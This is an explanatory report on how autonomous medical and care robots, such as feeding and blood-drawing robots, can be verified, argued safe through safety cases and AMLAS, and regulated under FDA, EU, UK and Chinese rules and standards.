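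Each additional unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification software can rule out most cases without examining them one by one, but the work still tends to grow steeply with network size.

The best-known success is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers proved, among other things, that it does not give inconsistent alerts within certain regions. Each of its networks has five inputs and 300 units. Researchers have since verified image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only against tiny changes to one image at a time. Foundation models that control robots often have billions of parameters.

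A proof about one image may also fail to establish what matters. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, which is little evidence of how the network performs in rain. For a feeding robot, steam from a bowl of soup could change pixels by far more than 0.06. There is also no way to define an open mouth exactly in terms of pixels, so an engineer can't state the most important requirement in a form that the software could prove.

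Formal verification suits small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning, such as force, speed and distance. A developer could use a large network to find the patient's mouth and a small, verified one to set the speed of approach. The proof would cover only the small network and would assume that its distance input is correct.

### Confining the learned part

Developers can also verify a simpler layer around the policy instead of the policy itself, such as the Simplex backups and barrier functions described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues accept that less needs to be proved about the learned component when a component without machine learning, such as a mechanical clutch, provides some of the protection.

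The main limitation of this approach is that some harmful actions break no physical rule. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of safety. Action safety means staying within physical limits, decision safety means doing something that makes sense in the situation, and human-centred safety means respecting what people intend and expect. Limits on force and speed protect only action safety. A robot could stay within them and still offer food that the user is allergic to, or bring a second spoonful while the user is choking on the first.

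This can greatly reduce the benefit. Suppose 90% of a policy's dangerous actions would break a force or speed limit, and the verified layer stops 99% of those. The share of dangerous actions that gets through is:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.109

The layer makes the robot about nine times safer, not a hundred times. Most of the remaining unsafe actions are ones the layer was not designed to stop. Hand-written checks could cover some of these. For example, the robot could refuse any food that is not on the user's list and wait for a caregiver to confirm that the user has swallowed.

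The layer may also depend on a learned component, such as a network that measures the distance to the face. Because a clutch works without any learned component, a certifier can rely more on mechanical limits than on software limits of the same nominal strength.

### Limiting the conditions of use

A claim is easier to support if it covers less. Azeem and colleagues suggest that when developers can't show a general-purpose model to be safe in general, it may be appropriate to validate the robot for particular settings. The intended conditions of use define those settings. For a feeding robot, they might include these:

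| Condition | Who or what checks it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The room is bright enough for the camera | A light sensor | Sunlight from behind the user hides the face |
| The user is sitting upright | The caregiver, then the camera | The user slowly slumps during the meal |
| The food is on the tested list | The caregiver | A visitor brings something else |
| The user can swallow safely | A clinician | Swallowing gets worse between appointments |

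Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor assumptions like these while the system is in use and to plan what to do if one no longer holds. Only the first condition is easy for a robot to monitor by itself. The last is the most dangerous, and the robot may have no sensor that can detect it. Someone must therefore be responsible for checking it, and a certifier should ask who that person is.

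Conditions of use also tend to loosen over time. The NHS guidance advises manufacturers to state a component's intended use and limitations from the start, so that nobody gradually extends its use until it becomes unsafe. This is a particular risk with robots that understand speech, because a user who can ask for soup will eventually ask for a pill. The developer should block tasks that the tests did not cover, even if the robot could probably do them.

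Excluding everyone who has spasms would make the evidence much stronger, but the people most at risk are often those who most need the robot. It seems better to start with narrow conditions and widen them group by group as evidence comes in.

### How a safety case works

No single method covers the whole robot, so a developer has to combine proofs, tests and restrictions on use. A safety case does this with claims, arguments and evidence. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the fork cannot press harder than 20 newtons". Evidence establishes a fact; a record of force measurements is one example. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the testers measured the force with the arm in its worst position and a worn clutch.

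Engineers usually split a large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to support directly. Many draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which also shows the context in which each claim applies and the assumptions behind it. Yan and colleagues reproduce a standard example in which the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. A claim below it is that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, and the assumption "All hazards have been identified" appears beside the argument. That assumption is rarely true, as the earlier comparisons of hazard lists showed, but the diagram at least makes it visible.

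Older safety cases, for aircraft or nuclear plants, depend on components whose behaviour engineers specified in advance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that such cases therefore fit modern AI systems poorly, because the evidence for these systems is often statistical and may change. Developers can still use the safety case format, but more of their claims will be statistical, such as "fails less than once in 10,000 meals under these conditions", and fewer will be proofs.

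### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the method in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, shows how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Applied to the classifier that tells a feeding robot what kind of contact it has made, it would work as follows:

1. **Scope.** The team takes the robot's safety requirements from the hazard analysis and decides which of them depend on the classifier. It might have to recognise a spasm in time for the arm to yield.
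2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into measurable targets, such as recognising 99% of spasms within 50 milliseconds, whatever the user's posture. The targets concentrate on dangerous mistakes, because taking a spasm for a bite is worse than the reverse.
3. **Data.** The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The contacts should come from the same fork and sensor, and from people with the disabilities that users will have. The team then divides the data into separate sets for training, internal testing and final verification.
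4. **Learning.** The developers train several models, choose one and record why. They also test it internally against the targets.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen, or prove some of its properties formally.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the robot and tests the two together in realistic situations. It also predicts which errors will still occur and designs the robot to tolerate them.

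At each stage, the team writes the matching part of the argument. A problem at a later stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The method requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the whole method to a car's emergency braking system, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence.

The third and fifth stages are likely to be the hardest for a feeding robot. To support the 99% target with 95% confidence, the verifiers need about 300 spasms without a miss. If users have a spasm in one of every 1,000 approaches, as in the earlier example, collecting 300 would take about 300,000 approaches, or 10,000 meals. Actors could imitate 300 spasms in a few days, but the team would have to argue that imitated spasms are similar enough to real ones.

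AMLAS also does not help to decide how safe is safe enough, because it takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. Imrie and colleagues have adapted it to reinforcement learning, which has no fixed set of data to check, so the third stage produces plans for training and testing instead. They have demonstrated this adaptation only on the simulated vehicle.

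### What healthcare manufacturers made of it

Laher and colleagues asked two manufacturers to compare AMLAS with their own practice, and each took part in three one-hour workshops. One makes the breast-screening software, and the other makes software that predicts which patients are likely to need emergency care. Both found the method workable and were already doing much of what it requires, though for other reasons.

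The most important difference was that both manufacturers judged safety mainly by performance scores. One said that safety and performance were hard to separate because a more accurate model is safer. AMLAS recommends starting from the hazards of the whole clinical process and deriving the model's requirements from them, but neither manufacturer did this. This is a serious gap because a good average score can hide poor results for an unusual group of patients. The NHS guidance that followed makes the same point and warns that a high score means little for rare conditions if the data contain few examples of them.

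The manufacturers also raised practical objections. One found it hard to set data aside for verification because good data are scarce, and worried that engineers would see safety work as a distraction from building models. Laher and colleagues noted that AMLAS lacks stages for the period after deployment, when monitoring and updates begin.

The review concludes that AMLAS is suitable for healthcare if manufacturers get extra guidance. This is limited support, because neither manufacturer makes robots and one of the reviewers helped write AMLAS. A robot also raises questions that scan-reading software doesn't, such as what the arm should do in the half-second after the model makes a mistake.

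### A short safety case for a feeding robot

The feeding robot from earlier sections can serve as an example. The top claim is that it seriously injures its user in no more than one in a million meals, under the conditions of use listed above. Four claims support this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis has found the important hazards | Two teams' separate lists, which largely agree | Both teams may have missed the same thing |
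| The policy makes a dangerous movement in at most one meal in 100 | 300 test meals without one | The test users may differ from this user |
| The monitor stops 99% of dangerous movements | 300 deliberately caused failures, all stopped | Real failures may look different |
| Excessive pressure causes serious injury at most one time in 100 | Studies of pain in healthy adults, and tests on tissue | Frail users are easier to injure |

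Multiplying the rates, as in the earlier calculation, gives a rate of one meal in 10,000 for excessive pressure and one meal in a million for serious injury.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption, shared by the second and third claims, that the people in the tests resemble the person who will use the robot. If a user's spasms are unlike anything in the data, the policy will probably fail more often and the monitor will probably detect a smaller share of the failures. Suppose the policy fails in one meal in 20 and the monitor misses one failure in ten. The arm then presses too hard in one meal in 200, which is 50 times as often as claimed. A user who eats three meals a day could expect a serious injury about once in 18 years, instead of once in 900 years. If the user is also frail enough to be seriously injured by one such press in ten, the expected time between injuries falls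 to less than two years.

More test meals with the same people would not repair this link. Testing the robot with each new user before anyone relies on it, with a caregiver's hand on the stop button, would help more. Better still, the developer could fit a clutch that slips at a force too low to injure even a frail user. The clutch does not need to recognise a spasm, so it works equally well for people missing from the data.

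### Do safety cases hide doubt?

The usual criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that its robot is safe will look for supporting evidence and may not notice contrary evidence. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has made this criticism. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

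A neat diagram can also hide how doubts add up, because a reader who checks the boxes one at a time will find each of them convincing. If a safety case needs six claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%.

Safety cases can also leave out things that are hard to show in a diagram. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects on assuring autonomous systems, seven of them in health and social care, and found that only one had used a method for studying the wider system of people and work around the technology. The safety case for a feeding robot could describe its neural network in detail but include only one line about the caregiver, who may be looking after three other people.

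One response is to have someone independent look for flaws in the safety case. AMLAS requires independent verification of the model, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe having a government body or an accredited third party examine the whole case. This should help if the reviewers have enough time and expertise, and can reject the case. A reviewer whom the manufacturer chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient. Paying reviewers partly for the flaws they find might be more effective.

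Defenders also recommend writing doubts into the case. Alongside the claim that the policy fails in at most one meal in 100, the team would list reasons the claim might be false, such as "all the tests were at lunchtime, and this user is more tired in the evening". It would then answer each doubt with evidence or mark it as unresolved. This makes problems harder to forget, though a biased team can still choose doubts it knows how to answer.

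The strongest reply is to keep testing the safety case after release. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking its claims to monitors in the running system. If a monitor detects that an assumption is false, or if confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 95%, the software reopens the claim and someone has to review it. So far they have built only the pre-release part, which they demonstrated on a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. They also cite a survey that found engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent mistakes.

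Even a simple check of the safety case against field data could be useful. The feeding robot's safety case predicts that the arm will press too hard in at most one meal in 10,000. A hundred users eat about 9,000 meals in a month, so the manufacturer should expect no more than about 0.9 such events. If the force sensors record four, the manufacturer should re-examine the prediction, because the chance of four or more would be about 1% if it were true.

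This works only for events that the robot can record, so caregivers also need an easy way to report injuries. The manufacturer should decide before release what will happen when a claim reopens, because if it waits until the events occur, it will be tempted to explain them away. For example, it could require every robot to slow down and a caregiver to stay within reach until the review is over.

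## What do regulators and standards require?

Regulators authorise a whole device for a stated use and do not certify its learned policy separately. Most of the laws they apply predate robots that choose their own actions, and none of those described below sets a separate standard of proof for autonomy. The evidence a manufacturer must provide therefore depends heavily on its robot's legal category.

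### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). A new robot usually reaches the market by one of three routes. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide, gives review times for these routes, which exclude the years of testing that may come first.

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | FDA review |
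|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called the predicate, is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | About 90 days |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate, but there is no predicate | General rules and rules written for this type of device are enough to control its risks | About 150 days |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The risk is high | The device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | About 180 to 360 days |

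Agler lists a fourth route, the humanitarian device exemption, for devices that would be used on fewer than 8,000 US patients a year. The manufacturer has to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. This route might suit a robot for people with a rare disability.

A 510(k) submission compares a new device with an older one, the predicate, which makes sense when the two differ little. Manufacturers cannot use this comparison if new technology raises different questions of safety, as autonomy can. FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a workshop notice, puts surgeon-controlled robots in Class II. If a manufacturer adds a function that finds and clips blood vessels by itself, the predicate's record cannot show how often the new robot would choose the wrong vessel, because the predicate never chose one. Agler warned manufacturers in August 2026 that when they add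 autonomy, "what was a Class II device may require PMA", and urged them to consult the FDA early.

So far, more autonomy has not always led to a stricter regulatory route. The FDA cleared all three Level 3 surgical robots described at the start. A company could also add one small autonomous function at a time, using each version as the predicate for the next. The final robot might be very different from the first, even if no single change seemed large enough to require premarket approval.

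The ReWalk exoskeleton went through the De Novo process in 2014, and later exoskeletons could then use it as a predicate. The first robot of a kind therefore sets much of the standard for later ones, so weak evidence for it could affect a whole family of devices.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit. According to the insurer Medmarc's article *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), this appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, although American surgeons first used a robot in a hip replacement in 1992.

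*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the main topics of the 50-page draft, including system stability, delays between command and movement, control of instrument position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data and training. Many of these topics match recorded failures of surgical robots, such as lost video and instruments that move without a command.

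The FDA's draft guidance excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon controls from outside the operating room. The FDA says only that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. According to Medmarc, the guidance covers software-controlled systems with the console in the same operating room as the patient, under a qualified practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A robot that mills bone while a surgeon watches is supervised, but it also moves the cutter by itself. The FDA should make clear in the final version whether the guidance covers such a robot.

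Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal tests and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents manufacturers, asked in November for more risk-based, less prescriptive guidance, Targeted News Service reported.

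The request about simulation is reasonable, because developers need to know what evidence would convince the FDA to trust a simulated result. Limiting the cybersecurity requirements is harder to justify for a machine that can move a blade inside a patient, although duplicated paperwork would raise costs without improving safety.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing its guidance on surgical robots, issuing final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives, and publishing a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Even if all three appear on time, there will still be no guidance specifically for autonomous surgical robots. Another US health agency, ARPA-H, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years to develop such robots, including ones that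 would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

### The December workshop

The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience. The agenda covered terminology, technical questions, benefits and risks, and ideas for future policy.

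RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that participants heard the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that developments in several fields have sped up progress in autonomy. A workshop does not create requirements. The work also seems to be at an early stage, because terminology was still on the agenda and a rule for autonomous robots would first have to define them.

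### The discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out its ideas. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

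The paper may still matter for robots that plan with general-purpose models. It describes a grid for judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the four levels of independence. The surgical and needle examples here are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

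| Position | What a robot's software might do |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Show the surgeon where a blood vessel probably lies |
| Informational, action-directing | Tell the surgeon to stop cutting |
| Action-taking, supervised by a clinician | Cut along an approved plan while the surgeon watches |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Choose a vein and insert the needle without anyone's approval |

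*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, which considers both the probability and severity of harm. In this comparison, less human oversight means a higher probability that a wrong output leads to harm. This is sensible, but the grid leaves out how often the output is wrong. A fully autonomous robot that errs once in a million uses could be safer than a supervised one that errs once in 100, especially if the supervisor has no time to react.

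The grid also has practical gaps. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. A manufacturer could therefore place its robot on the grid without learning whether it needs a clinical trial.

For testing, the FDA is considering an approach modelled partly on how clinicians earn and keep their credentials, through examinations, supervised practice and later checks. A device would first go through benchmarking, or standard tests of its knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour outside the clinic, and then clinical confirmation. Lenz lists several possible methods, including tests on past patients' data, meetings with people playing standard patients, prospective studies and shadow deployment, in which the software makes recommendations that nobody acts on.

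According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA accepts that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual sampling to be practical. The agency would test the finished device rather than the underlying model alone. That suits robots well, because the same model could be harmless in a soft arm and dangerous in a strong one.

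The comparison with clinicians has limits. An examiner can assume that a student who passes also has ordinary human abilities, such as noticing that a patient is choking, but can't assume this about a robot. Shadow deployment is also a weaker test for a robot than for software that reads scans, because the robot's proposed movements are not carried out and so never affect what happens next. A developer who looked only at shadow results might choose the more dangerous of two versions, as could have happened in the rabbit appendix study.

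One idea for models that a robot's manufacturer buys from someone else is that the developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the FDA, and device companies could refer to that file with permission. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes in these models. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency sought views on systems that take several steps by themselves, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to review their actions.

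Such rules may not cover every robot with a learned policy. The paper defines generative AI as AI that produces synthetic content, such as text, images or "other digital content". A model that produces motor commands might count, but a classifier that labels contact with a fork probably would not. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in September that generative AI was not yet in regulated use in any device on the US market.

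### What a change control plan permits

US law already lets a manufacturer change a device's learned policy without a new submission if a predetermined change control plan, authorised with the device, covers the change. The FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices divides them into three parts. Suppose a company makes a robot that draws blood from the inner elbow of adult outpatients, and wants to keep retraining the network that finds veins:

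1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. Here, the company may retrain the network on more ultrasound scans of adult outpatients, but may not change how the needle moves.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release it. The new version might have to find veins at least as well as the authorised one on a set of scans that the developers have never seen, both overall and in patients with difficult veins. If it fails, the company keeps the old version.
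3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other and the rest of the robot.

The details of the second part can determine whether the plan protects patients. Suppose it allows each update to lower first-attempt success by one percentage point from the previous version. A robot that starts at 94.5%, like Aletta, could fall to 90.5% after four updates and still comply with the plan. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised prevents these drops from adding up.

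Testing on patients would also be slow. The company would need nearly 9,000 blood draws with each version to rule out a fall of one percentage point with 95% confidence and have a 90% chance of passing if the versions are equally good. Testing on stored scans is much quicker, which is one reason such a plan suits the choice of vein better than the movement of the needle.

The plan would cover some changes to this robot but not others.

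| Proposed change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the network on more scans of adult outpatients | Yes, if it passes the planned tests |
| Adopt a new ultrasound probe | Only if the plan describes the probe and how to test it |
| Draw blood from children | No, because this changes the intended use |
| Let the robot choose its own needle path | No, because the plan excludes changes to needle movement |
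| Skip a planned test because an update is urgent | No, because the company must follow the authorised protocol |

Changes outside the plan may require a new submission. A company cannot use a plan to turn a robot authorised for one task into a general-purpose one. A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically, but the company must specify in advance what those changes are and how it will check them. That would be very hard to do for a policy that could learn almost anything.

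### One robot under three European laws

The same blood-drawing robot would fall under three European Union laws. The most important is the Medical Device Regulation. It places robots that remove blood in Class IIa or higher, on a scale from I to III, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The manufacturer must provide a risk analysis, a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring the robot after release.

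The regulation places powered treatment devices in Class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it gives closed-loop systems as an example. An autonomous robot that diagnosed bleeding and sealed the vessel might fall under this rule, but one that only draws blood for a laboratory would not, because it does not treat anyone.

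The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if its failure could endanger health and the device must be assessed by a notified body. The network that chooses a vein would meet both conditions. Its manufacturer would have to manage the quality of its training data, keep automatic logs, explain the system's limits to users, and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

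Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, override it, and stop it so that it halts "in a safe state". For the blood-drawing robot, the stop button must therefore do more than cut the power, because a rigid arm could leave the needle tearing at the vein. The Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no time limit for them to respond, so the hospital still has to work out the time budget described earlier.

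The Act has its own version of a change control plan. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that its manufacturer defined in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

The third law, the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It matters less for a medical robot, because the Medical Device Regulation applies machinery requirements only where they are more specific than its own. Rules to prevent people from being crushed between moving parts might be an example.

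The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed applying most AI requirements for medical devices through the Medical Device Regulation instead. That could spare manufacturers duplicate work, but patients would lose some protection if duties such as human oversight were not carried over.

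### The United Kingdom and China

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. The British regulator, the MHRA, has tightened the duties that apply after release and runs AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators work out how to test AI devices. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans. Under these principles, which are not binding, plans should be limited in scope and based on evidence.

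China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), puts most surgical robots in its highest-risk class, which requires approval at national level. Its 2022 guidelines for reviewing AI devices require a new review for major software updates but let manufacturers handle minor ones through their own quality systems. In July 2025 the NMPA said it would support the development of advanced devices, including medical robots, partly through clearer and faster review.

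### Standards written for robots

Laws usually state general goals, and technical standards fill in some of the detail. A manufacturer does not normally have to follow a particular standard, but doing so is often the easiest way to satisfy a regulator. Four documents are most relevant.

| Document | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment | Written mainly for robots that assist a surgeon |
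| IEC 80601-2-78 | Robots that physically interact with a patient to rehabilitate, assess or compensate for impaired movement | Covers medical products only |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them | Excludes medical devices |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Advice on describing and managing a medical device's degree of autonomy | A technical report, so it contains no requirements |

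The first two add to IEC 60601-1, the general standard behind the single-fault rule described earlier. ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and its second edition widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general. This could bring in more machines, but a standard that also covers robots in shops and hotels may give less guidance on protecting frail people at home.

It is not always clear which document in the table applies to a robot. A robot that draws blood is not clearly surgical, and it does not compensate for impaired movement. A feeding robot could fall under the rehabilitation standard if its manufacturer sells it as a medical device, or under ISO 13482 otherwise. The document that deals mainly with autonomy sets no requirements, although the other three do. None of the four specifies how often a learned policy may make a wrong decision.

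### Care robots sold as ordinary products

Whether a robot is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer declares. The EU definition includes products that compensate for a disability, so a robot arm advertised for people who cannot feed themselves is probably a medical device. The same arm advertised as a kitchen helper may not be, in which case its manufacturer would avoid a clinical evaluation even if many customers had disabilities.

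Agler explains that the US FDA does not actively regulate low-risk general wellness products, such as fitness trackers. This policy excludes any product that its manufacturer intends for treating or preventing disease. A robot that lifts people out of bed is hard to describe as low-risk, but a companion robot that sometimes steadies its owner's arm is a less clear case.

A robot regulated as a medical device might still appear to qualify for an exemption from premarket review. FDA regulations put simple aids for eating, dressing and moving patients in Class I and exempt them from this review. The category was meant for things like adapted spoons. A device loses the exemption if it uses a fundamentally different technology, and it would be difficult to argue that a robot arm with a learned policy does not.

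Products outside the medical rules are still regulated. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessment of some machines that use self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. But nobody would have to show that a non-medical robot is safe for a person with brittle bones or difficulty swallowing. Regulators would do better to look at who actually uses a robot and what it does to them. A company that knows from its sales that most of its kitchen arms are feeding disabled people should not be able to avoid the medical rules by marketing the arms as kitchen products.

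### Regulating the device or the practice of medicine

The FDA regulates devices but not doctors. US law bars it from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient for a purpose its label does not cover. States license practitioners, and hospitals decide who may perform which procedures.

This division assumes that a person makes the clinical decision. When a surgeon uses an ordinary robot on an organ that its label doesn't cover, the surgeon supplies the judgement. With an autonomous robot, some of that judgement comes from the robot's control policy, which may never have been tested on that organ. The surgeon could still legally try it, but would lack the knowledge that normally justifies that freedom. Software that blocks untested tasks would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent some uses that a surgeon had good reason to try.

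Whether software that only gives advice is legally a device depends partly on human review. Agler lists four conditions under which such software is not a device, and one is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A robot that acts before anyone can review its reasons does not qualify for this exemption.

Device authorisation and state rules both govern supervision. Aletta's authorisation allows one person to oversee three machines, but it does not determine who may do so in each state. California, for example, certifies the people who draw blood.

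SRS (2026), a robotic surgery society, planned a panel on which parts of remote surgery are device issues and which are matters of infrastructure, licensing, payment, liability or hospital permission. The backup surgeon may go unchecked if each authority assumes that another has done it. It seems sensible for the manufacturer's safety case to name everyone outside the company it relies on, and for a hospital to confirm in writing that those people exist.

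### Duties after release

Manufacturers have to report serious incidents to the regulator. The usual time limits differ.

| Place | Usual limit | Shorter limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm |
| European Union | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| Great Britain | 15 days, under rules in force since June 2025 | 10 days for a death, 2 for a serious threat to public health |

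US rules for reporting malfunctions are better suited to broken parts than to bad decisions by a robot. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose a feeding robot is specified to recognise 99% of a patient's spasms. If it misses one and nobody is hurt, the manufacturer could argue that the robot met its specification and that there was nothing to report. The regulator would then learn about the weakness only after an injury.

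Regulators could close this gap by requiring regular reports on autonomous robots, with total uses, missed detections, stops and human interventions among the figures. The reports would also provide the number of uses, which incident databases lack. The robots already record most of this information, so reporting it should take little extra work.

Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses, and to list the devices' software components. A robot's maker can usually release a change made only to strengthen security without a new FDA submission. This speeds up fixes, but any software change might also affect the robot's movements, so the maker still has to repeat the relevant tests.

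In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products but exempts medical devices, which have their own rules. A care robot sold as a household product would therefore be covered, and most of the Act's duties start in December 2027. A new EU product liability law treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under this law, a company can be liable for harm caused by a faulty update or by something the product learned after sale. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to limit what a robot can learn, even if the device rules allow more.

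### More proof first, or earlier access?

One reason to require stricter proof before release is that the present system detects harm poorly afterwards. The FDA's database misses most malfunctions, and German hospitals had used ROBODOC for years before researchers published its rate of dislocated hips from a randomised trial. SAGES, a surgeons' society, warns that autonomous systems could make life-threatening errors without human oversight. Stricter proof also matters because a surgical cut can't be undone, and hospitals that have paid for a robot may be slow to stop using it.

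Delay in authorising a device can also harm people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a framework that is too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, who gain from quicker authorisation, but the argument does not depend on their motives. A person who cannot get a carer at mealtimes is harmed each day that a safe feeding robot is unavailable.

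The earlier blood-drawing example can put rough numbers on this choice. Suppose clinicians seriously injure ten patients in every 100,000 draws, and a country performs ten million draws a year. If a new robot injures only five in 100,000, delaying it for a year means 500 avoidable injuries. If it injures 20 in 100,000, releasing it everywhere at once causes 1,000 extra injuries in the first year. Immediate release would then be better on average only if the chance of the higher injury rate is below one in three.

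A staged release does much better than either. Suppose the robot performs 100,000 draws in the first month while clinicians do the rest. A bad robot would cause about ten more injuries than clinicians would. Holding back a good one for that month would lead to just under 40 avoidable injuries. If the regulator ended the release at 12 serious injuries, it would stop a bad robot about 98% of the time and a good one less than 1% of the time.

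This works only if someone counts every serious injury, follows patients long enough to see delayed harm, and has the power to stop the release. It also works better for blood draws, which are frequent and usually minor, than for an operation performed 50 times a year at a hospital. A surgical robot would need stronger evidence before its first patient, because useful data would take years to collect and each failure could do more damage.

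The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of a similar trade, with the agency accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance on other devices allowed for this, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do it. That reluctance is understandable while companies control most of the data on how their robots perform. The trade would be safer if manufacturers had to hand over complete records and agreed in advance on the number of injuries that would end the release.
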